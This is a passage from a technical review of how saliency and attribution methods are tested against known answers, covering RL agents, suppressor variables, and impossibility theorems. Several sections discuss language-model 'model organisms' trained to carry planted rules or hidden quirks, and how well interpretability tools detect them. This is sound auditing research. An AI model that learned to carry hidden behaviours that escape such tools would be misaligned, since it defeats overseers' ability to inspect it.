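where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. If γ is 1, the added terms cancel along a route, leaving only the difference in Φ between the last state and the first. Two routes with the same start and end therefore gain the same amount. But a feature that enters only through Φ can have a large gradient. A saliency map that highlights it describes the network's output accurately and is misleading about what the reward encourages. The answer key for a reward function therefore has to specify whether it concerns the output or the policy that the reward produces.

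### Claims that fail counterfactual tests

Most claims about trained agents have been made without a known answer to check them against. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found saliency maps used as evidence for 46 claims about agents. Only three of those claims had further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own by changing the state of a game and recomputing the maps.

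One test by Atrey and colleagues concerned Breakout, in which players often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind it. The saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways or reflected the scene, the saliency around the tunnel changed considerably.

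In another game, Amidar, enemies near the player seemed more salient than distant ones. Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies and found almost no correlation between distance and saliency (−0.06 to 0.04).

The third claim was that the Amidar agent used the displayed score to guide its route, since the score was often as salient as the player. To test this, the researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse to different degrees, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. This is evidence against using the strength of the saliency to measure how the score affects play. However, the drop in performance supports the simpler reading of the map, that the score influences the agent.

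Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but can't explain it on their own. Their tests are good evidence against people's interpretations of the maps but weaker evidence against the maps themselves, because nobody knew what these agents had learned. An agent might respond to a gap only on one side of the screen, for example because its tunnels usually appeared there in training. A faithful map would then change when the tunnel moved, as the maps in the experiment did. The map would be correct even though the claim that the agent aims at tunnels was false.

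A tester who knows the right answer can tell these two possibilities apart. If the tester plants a rule about tunnels in an agent, and confirms by moving the bricks that the agent follows it everywhere, then a map that doesn't highlight the tunnel is wrong. The maps in the hint-pixel experiment passed a simple version of this test.

Few agent studies from 2025 and 2026 score saliency against a known answer. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency for agents as mainly an exploratory tool and notes a lack of systematic, quantitative analysis, which it addresses by studying patterns of attention in agents. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only for the feature they had inserted. It offers a simulated Atari console as a complex system with fully known workings, which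 makes the console a good subject for testing explanations. But knowing how the console works does not reveal what an agent trained on it computes.

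## Whether a feature that only cancels noise is part of the true structure

Suppose two sensors record a patient's brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest, s, mixed with the heartbeat, d. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The signal s and the heartbeat are independent, and a model has to recover s. The only linear model that does this without error is f = x₁ − x₂, so there is none of the ambiguity that copied features create.

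At s = 1 and d = 2, the sensors read x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and the model correctly outputs 1. Gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores with a zero baseline. But x₂ on its own carries no information about the target, s, and researchers disagree about whether its score of −2 is correct or a false positive.

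Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It can make predictions much more accurate. If s and d both have variance 1, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Adding x₂ reduces the error to zero.

### The case for marking only features related to the target

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn neuroscientists about interpreting a model's weights. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient only has to extract s accurately, so weights of 1 and −1 are ideal. But a surgeon who wants to spare the tissue that produces s needs to know where that tissue is, and the weight on the second sensor could lead them to the wrong place.

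Keeping only the features with the largest weights does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people who hear that a feature is important usually assume such an association. They then work out what popular methods do in a task with one informative feature and one suppressor.

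| Nonzero score for the suppressor | Zero score for the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients | Pattern (covariance of the feature with the model's output) |
| LIME | M-plots (average output at each value of the feature) |
| SHAP, with either way of filling in absent features | FIRM (how much that average varies) |
| Counterfactual explanations | PatternAttribution (relevance propagation that uses patterns) |
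| Permutation importance, partial dependence plots | Shapley values of the explained variance, computed from a single model |

The methods on the right use the training data as well as the model. In the sensor example, the model's output is s, which is independent of x₂, so the pattern method gives x₂ a score of zero.

Conditional Shapley values also use the data, but they don't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues described them as true to the data. If s and d are normally distributed with variance 1, the expected output is 1.5 given x₁ = 3 alone, 0 given x₂ = 2 alone, and 1 given both. The Shapley values are therefore 1.25 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂.

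Deletion tests don't detect the problem either. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 3, so an explanation scores higher if it marks x₂. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for their task and object to using such tests as a standard of correctness.

### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduces image tasks that contain suppressors. Each 64-by-64-pixel image shows a T, an L or both over a background of random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use pixels beside a shape to cancel the noise on top of it. The answer key marks the shapes but not these background pixels.

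There are four tasks:

- Linear: a T near one corner or an L near the opposite corner, added to the background.
- Multiplicative: the same shapes, multiplied with the background.
- Rigid: one shape, randomly moved and rotated.
- XOR: both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on a linear model and two kinds of neural network, all of which reached at least 80% accuracy. They measured the share of attribution inside the key, and how much of the heatmap's importance would have to move, and how far, to match the key's pixels. No method was best in every case. Scores were usually lower on smoothed noise than on random noise. In the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, an edge detector beat nearly all the methods.

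Suppressors may not explain the whole drop, because the shapes were also fainter on smoothed noise in every task except XOR. The edge detector had an advantage, since the shapes had much sharper edges than the smoothed background.

The models probably used the background. In the linear task, the linear model's accuracy rose from 89.7% on random noise to 100% on smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter. This makes sense if the model used neighbouring pixels to cancel noise. A heatmap that marked those pixels would then lose points even though the model used them.

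### The case for marking what the model uses

If the second sensor breaks and reads zero, the model's output rises from 1 to 3. An engineer who saw a score of zero for x₂ might have removed that sensor as unnecessary. The model also fails if the heartbeat starts to reach the first sensor twice as strongly. The sensors then read 5 and 2, and the output is again 3. Someone debugging these failures needs to know that the model subtracts x₂.

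"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, proposes an axiom that supports counting a noise-cancelling feature as part of the true structure. If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The inputs (3, 2) and (3, 0) give outputs of 1 and 3, so x₂ must get a nonzero score.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, reply that such axioms are sensible checks but do not define a correct explanation. In a paper they updated in April 2026, they also question what it means for a model to use a feature. A stronger heartbeat raises both sensor readings by the same amount, so the output does not change. But a sensor fault can change x₂ without changing x₁, and then the output does change. The two sides are considering different interventions, and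 a sensor fault is a realistic one.

The pattern method shows what an engineer would lose by relying on association alone. The table gives each sensor's covariance with the output of three models, again with variances of 1.

| Model | Weight on x₂ | Pattern score of x₁ | Pattern score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ − 0.5 · x₂ | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The score of x₂ is zero for the model that uses it most and highest for the model that ignores it. The score measures how much of the heartbeat remains in the output, which is useful to know but is almost the opposite of how much the model relies on the second sensor. The last two rows also show that the pattern method meets the association definition only if the model removes the noise completely.

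An example in *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) supports both sides. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Each gram of carbohydrate raises the glucose reading by 0.4, and diabetes raises it by 40. Conditional Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe therefore want carbohydrates to score zero.

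But suppose two patients both have a glucose reading of 125. By the formula, the probability of diabetes is about 96% for a patient who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and below 0.01% for one who ate 100 grams. A doctor who asks why the model cleared the second patient needs to know how much carbohydrate that patient ate.

### One explanation, two grades

Lee and colleagues derive their expected scores from the model's formula, so under their approach 3 and −2 would be exactly right for the sensors. *XAI-TRIS* would count the score on x₂ as a false positive. The next table grades two explanations of the same model by F1, treating every feature with a nonzero score as marked.

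| Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Key: features associated with the target | Key: features the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The ranking reverses even though the model, the data and the explanations stay the same. The result of a benchmark that compared gradient times input with the pattern method on this task would therefore depend mostly on how its designer defined the true structure.

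*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) uses the first kind of key on brain scans. It counts strong marks more than 2 cm outside the target region as false positives, partly because that part of the image contains effectively no information about the label. But a network can use a suppressor to cancel noise even though the suppressor contains no information about the label by itself, so the lack of information does not show that the network ignores the area.

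### Features that matter only in combination

The association definition also has trouble with features that interact. In the XOR task, each shape is equally often bright and dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Under a strict reading of the definition, the whole image would be unimportant. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features as important if they are associated with the target by construction.

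Martin and Haufe acknowledge that testing features one at a time is not enough. Their cc-Shapley method evaluates each feature together with the others, but treats the others as if an experimenter had set their values rather than observed them. The method therefore requires knowing which variables cause which. Breakfast then scores zero, and its help in interpreting the glucose reading is credited to glucose.

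Two invented cases show how much a feature's role depends on the causal story. In the first, a lamp is on when two switches are in the same position. In the second, someone encrypts a message bit by flipping it or leaving it alone according to a random key bit, and a model has to recover the message from the encrypted bit and the key. If we code every value as +1 or −1, the target is x₁ · x₂ in both cases, and the data and the best model are identical.

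When the target is 1, cc-Shapley gives each switch a score of ½. In the encryption case it gives the encrypted bit ½ and the key 0, because the key helps cause the encrypted bit but has no effect on the message. No method that sees only the data and the model could produce both sets of scores. A zero for the key is reasonable for someone studying where messages come from, but strange for someone who wants to know how the model decrypts them.

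### Recent attempts to remove the problem

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, which extends the pattern method to nonlinear models. Like LIME, it first fits a simple linear model around one input. It then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output among similar training examples. It uses this output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task, not the model.

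PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, but with smoothed noise in the rigid task it did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Every method's settings were also tuned using the known answers, which would be impossible on real data.

Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on small *XAI-TRIS* images with smoothed noise. On average, the best three brought scores nearly back to those for images with random noise, but the gains varied between methods and models.

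The sensor example is a reason for caution about this result. Sphering, one of the three methods, turns the second sensor's reading into (2d − s)/√5. This new feature correlates with the target, so giving it a nonzero score is now correct under the association definition. But the feature mixes both sensors, and the explanation describes a new model trained on such mixtures.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations distinguish an informative feature from one that a network might only need to cancel. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did.

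The first network relied on the watermark. The area under its ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, while the second network stayed at about 0.89. Yet the five explanation methods gave the watermark almost the same importance in both networks. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in its importance score. Its presence in the test picture explained 45 to 67% across all three kinds of network.

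This looks like a failure under either definition, unless the second network used the watermark just as heavily to cancel it. A further test makes that explanation less plausible. The researchers reversed the coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and accuracy was similar, but for two of the methods the watermark now lowered the importance scores of its area in all three settings. These scores seem to depend heavily on raw pixel values.

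### Which purpose needs which answer

Association is the better standard when the explanation is meant to reveal something about the world, as the surgeon's is. But association is only a first filter in a search for causes. A watermark can be associated with dogs without causing anything, and testing features one at a time would miss both of the lamp's switches.

Debugging tasks, such as predicting the effect of a broken sensor or deciding which inputs to remove, depend on which features the model uses, including suppressors, which only cancel noise. A model that uses a suppressor does not necessarily need correcting. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues warn that removing a harmless suppressor could make a model less accurate.

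Some questions require knowing both whether a model uses a feature and whether that feature predicts the target on its own. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may treat the attribute as evidence about job performance, or it may subtract the attribute's influence from another feature, as the sensor model subtracts the heartbeat. A regulator who knows only that the weight is nonzero can't tell which of these the model is doing.

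A testbed can separately record whether changing a feature alone changes the model's output and whether the feature alone predicts the target. Changing x₂ alone changes the output, but x₂ alone does not predict the target. The same is true of each of the lamp's switches, so these two facts don't distinguish x₂ from a switch. The answer key should therefore also include how the data were generated, which the designer of a synthetic task already knows.

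## Whether results from testbeds carry over to other models

People expect a saliency method that fails on an easy testbed task to fail on harder tasks, and a method that passes to work on other models too.

A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose, for example, that half of all methods would work on the model an auditor cares about, and that 95% of those methods pass an easy test, as do half of the methods that would not work. A pass then raises the probability that a method would work from 50% to 66%, while a failure lowers it to 9%.

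Most of this difference disappears if the test is harder than it looks. If a flaw in the testbed makes 30% of the good methods fail, 58% of the methods that pass would work for the auditor, and so would 38% of those that fail. Inferring that a method that fails on the testbed will also fail on other models therefore depends on the testbed being easier in every way that affects the method.

Synthetic testbeds are often easier than more realistic settings. The heatmaps that Kim and colleagues tested scored lower once photographs replaced the black backgrounds, and insertion and deletion tests became less reliable once *AttributionLab*'s network reacted to unfamiliar colours. But simple networks can also be harder. On Lee and colleagues' cancellation unit, the gradient methods had larger errors on the hand-built networks than on the trained ones.

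### Failures that may come from a damaged model

Zhong and colleagues used the inference from failure to argue that Pando's negative results matter. Wang and colleagues checked whether the original training method could have affected those results. They took 80 car models that give only decisions, 20 for each depth of rule, and trained a new model on each rule from the same starting point. Zhong and colleagues had trained their models to reproduce the correct answers, while Wang and colleagues used preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The new models had to reach the same 95% accuracy. With the default settings, they did so for all 20 rules of depth 1 but only 7 of the 20 rules of depth 4, so the others needed individual tuning.

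They compared both versions with the original Gemma model. One measure was MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers a language model grades out of 10. Another was how often a language model could tell a car model's mathematical reasoning from the original model's, where 50% is chance.

| Depth | Chat score, released | Chat score, retrained | Reasoning recognised, released | Reasoning recognised, retrained |
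|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 77.5% | 53.0% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 76.0% | 57.6% |

The original model scored 7.5 on chat. The released models were worse at chat, especially those with deep rules, and their reasoning was recognisably different. Retraining repaired most of this damage.

Wang and colleagues then ran nine of Pando's tools and baselines on both versions. They repeated each run five times because the agent that writes down the rule can give very different answers from run to run. On one depth-3 model, five runs with relevance patching correctly predicted between 47% and 87% of the decisions.

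The logit lens showed the clearest link with the models' general quality. Its accuracy improved most on the models that recovered the most knowledge and chat ability. Changes in four measures of quality explained 25% of the variation in its gains, in addition to what depth explained, compared with 1% for plain gradients.

For example, one depth-3 model has a rule that depends on brand, seats and price. When the agent used the logit lens on the released version, it wrote a rule about price alone in four of five runs and usually predicted 56% of the decisions correctly. On the retrained version, it included the brand in four of five runs and usually predicted about 77%. The planted rule and the ten example decisions were the same both times. This shows that a tool can fail on a planted rule because of how the rule was planted. Wang and colleagues chose this model as an illustration, so it doesn't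 show how often retraining a model improves a tool's results.

Wang and colleagues' results do not show whether gradients and relevance patching kept their advantage after retraining. The appendix on the Pando models relates changes in accuracy to changes in model quality, but does not give each tool's average accuracy before and after. The advantage may have shrunk, because with relevance patching, the models whose chat scores recovered most tended to gain less accuracy. But this relationship is not statistically significant after correction for testing nine tools. Wang and colleagues measured 160 accuracies for each tool, so publishing two averages per tool would show whether the advantage lasted.

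They also found that comparisons between different models can mislead. Among the released models, those with better general abilities had rules that were easier to recover. This was true even for the agent that saw only ten decisions, although a model's chat ability can't affect what those decisions reveal. The explanation was that simple rules are easier to recover and also do less damage to general abilities during training. A rule's depth doesn't fully show how simple it is, because different branches of a tree can lead to the same answer. For 10 of the 20 rules of depth 2, a single field was enough to reproduce every decision in the sample. Comparing two versions of the same rule avoids this problem.

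### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

The inference from success has a similar weakness, because a tool may find a behaviour only when someone has planted it in a particular way. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this on model organisms, which are models trained to show a known behaviour. They trained 61 small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

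Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Six trained the model further on chat transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated text. The seventh worked the quirk into the data of an ordinary preference-training stage, which is closer to how a real model might acquire a habit. They also made 96 distilled models, which learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model with a different architecture.

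A strong quirk may be easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In each group, nearly all rates were within six percentage points of the seventh method's rate.

They then tested four ways of reading a model's internal activity:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity.
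- Activation steering adds the difference in activity between the trained and original models while the model writes about something else. A language model then guesses the quirk from the text.
- The logit lens is the same tool as in Pando.
- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

Saliency was not among the methods they tested.

For all four methods, the gap between the most and least readable models was usually large. The table shows how often activation oracles led to the correct quirk.

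| How the model learned the quirk | Success |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, average | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, in an ordinary preference-training stage | 10.8% |
| Distilled, average | 16.3% |
| Distilled from models trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained on preferences | 5.6% |

A researcher who tested oracles only on directly trained models would have greatly overestimated how well the oracles work on distilled models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that extra training on unnatural text may leave a recognisable trace, and that a distilled model lacks this trace because it learns from its teacher's ordinary answers.

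The ranking of training methods from easy to hard changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. Mixing in unrelated text, which researchers often recommend to make quirks less conspicuous, substantially lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so these gaps are probably not just noise between training runs.

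More realistic training does not make every tool less successful. The quirk was especially hard to find with oracles and steering in the models from the ordinary preference-training stage. But when Wang and colleagues reran the logit lens on some of these models, without comparing them with the originals, it worked best on models trained with preferences. For the submarine quirk, it gave relevant words a total probability of 0.087% in the model from the ordinary preference-training stage and 0.016% in the two trained on transcripts. Both probabilities are tiny, but the oracle results would lead one to expect the opposite order.

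It is unclear how much saliency results would vary in the same way. The four tools mostly looked for traces of a quirk in unrelated text, whereas saliency explains an output on a particular input. Models that respond to the same inputs in the same way might therefore differ less in their saliency maps than in their internal activity. But two models can agree on all the test inputs and still have different gradients, as the networks in Hao's and Lee and colleagues' testbeds show. Testing this on the released models would take further work, because their triggers are broad contexts such as food, and nobody has established which words should score highly.

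Until someone runs such a test, it is safest to treat Pando's results for gradients and relevance patching as results for one training method on one small base model. Repeating the experiments on the 80 retrained models and a set of distilled ones would show much more about whether the results carry over than adding more rules trained the same way.

### Untrained networks as a control

A method can also pass a test for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to describe any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant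 mechanism.

For saliency, the paper relies on the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Its own experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a trained language model, did much better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive, but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A network with random weights still passes on information from its input, and a probe can learn to use it.

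The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on B random networks of the same design and count how many score at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

For example, suppose a saliency method has an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 in a testbed, and scores at least 0.80 on two of 20 random networks. Then p = (2 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.14. The method beats the 0.5 expected from guessing, but there is little evidence that its score depends on anything the network learned. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test, since the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

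A random network as a control would help interpret several image results, such as the clean backgrounds in some SMERF heatmaps and guided backpropagation's high score in Red-Fetch-Green. The edge detectors in other benchmarks serve a similar purpose, but a random network also reveals effects of the architecture.

For saliency, however, the test needs a different answer key from the one the paper suggests. The paper compares each network's explanation with that same network's behaviour, and suggests measuring how well attribution scores correlate with the real effects of changing the input. If those changes were the same single-feature replacements that exact occlusion uses, occlusion's scores would correlate perfectly for the trained network and for every random network, so p would be 1. Occlusion would be working correctly, because a random network does respond to its input and occlusion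 measures how. To find out whether a heatmap reflects learning, a tester should instead compare the random networks' heatmaps with the trained network's answer key.

Models with planted rules allow a stricter control. Zhong and colleagues compared a field's scores between models that use the field and models that don't. All these models had the same kind of training and can read the descriptions, so a difference in scores is much more specific to the rule than a difference from a random network.

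*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the random-network test a low bar. A method can pass it even if several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

For some popular methods, success on one model provably can't carry over to all others. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who uses a feature's score to infer how the output would change if the feature did. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would help.

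The main theorem has three conditions. First, the method must be complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X is drawn from the baseline distribution. With a single baseline input x′, the right side is f(x) − f(x′).

Second, the method must be linear. If the model is a sum of one function per feature, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients (for reasonably smooth models) and the usual version of SHAP are complete and linear.

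Third, the class of possible models must include models that behave near the input in any way the user wants to test, and that follow straight lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size can behave this way. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Under these conditions, no way of interpreting the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Two loan models illustrate the proof. Income ranges from 0 to 1, the applicant's income is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.

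| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the applicant's income rises slightly, the output rises in model A and falls in model B. But a complete method has to give income a score of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both. Bilodeau and colleagues' general proof works as follows:

1. Choose any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling.
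2. Build a model for each behaviour, continue it in straight lines outside the neighbourhood, and give the other features no effect.
3. By linearity, income gets the score it would get as the only feature. By completeness, this score is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
4. Adjust the slope of a line outside the neighbourhood. This changes the average over the baseline, and therefore the score, but leaves the behaviour near the input as it was. The score can be set to any value, so both models can have the same one.
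5. Someone who sees only the score has to treat the two models alike. If they answer "falling" with probability h, they are right with probability h for one model and 1 − h for the other, as if they had ignored the score.

The bandit has a similar case, because a rule that gives a reward only between 0.65 and 0.95 has the same Shapley value at 0.9 as the original rule.

The score of 0.5 for income is correct in both loan models because it describes the change from the baseline. The theorem rules out using that score to answer a different question. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which are 1 in model A and −1 in model B and correctly describe the effect of small enough changes. It also does not apply to linear models, where a feature has the same effect everywhere.

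A single contrived pair of models is enough to prove the theorem, but real networks may rarely behave like that pair. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result about averages for a much simpler class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the slope for more than a quarter of the models.

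They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The tabular results are a serious warning to anyone who uses SHAP to decide which way to change a feature. The image results matter less for how people use heatmaps, because the experiments tested predictions about single pixels, while people usually want to know about an object or a region. A method could predict the effect of one pixel poorly and still highlight the right object.

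Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times, much like a sweep in the bandit. They calculate that if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether ten pixels matter, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

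### The reply that a testbed restricts the class of models

A testbed's designer can reply that the theorem needs a rich class of models, which a testbed deliberately excludes. If a tester knows that x₁ is uniform and that the bandit gives a reward only when x₁ is above a single cut-off, a Shapley value of 0.7 at a rewarded input means the cut-off is exactly 0.7. Knowing that there is only one cut-off excludes the rule that gives a reward only between 0.65 and 0.95.

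*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) supports this reply with a more general analysis. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could behave, given what someone already knows about the model. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if its gradients and curvature are known to be small. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for trees of limited depth. Pando's rules are trees with a depth of at most four, so they belong to a class for which explanations can be informative.

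This reply explains how a method can pass a testbed despite the theorem, but it also means that the restriction supplies part of the answer. The Shapley value of 0.7 locates the cut-off only if we already know there is just one. Pando's tree search had a similar advantage because it assumed the rule was a shallow tree. A pass therefore carries over only to models that satisfy the same restriction, and an auditor usually doesn't know whether an ordinary network does.

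Training may well produce a much narrower range of networks than the theorem allows. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that gradients did well on some tabular datasets because the networks had learned quite simple functions. But an auditor can't assume that a particular network has learned a simple function without checking, for example by varying its input features over a range and recording the output. If that range covers the change the auditor is interested in, the recorded outputs show its effect and the auditor doesn't need a saliency score.
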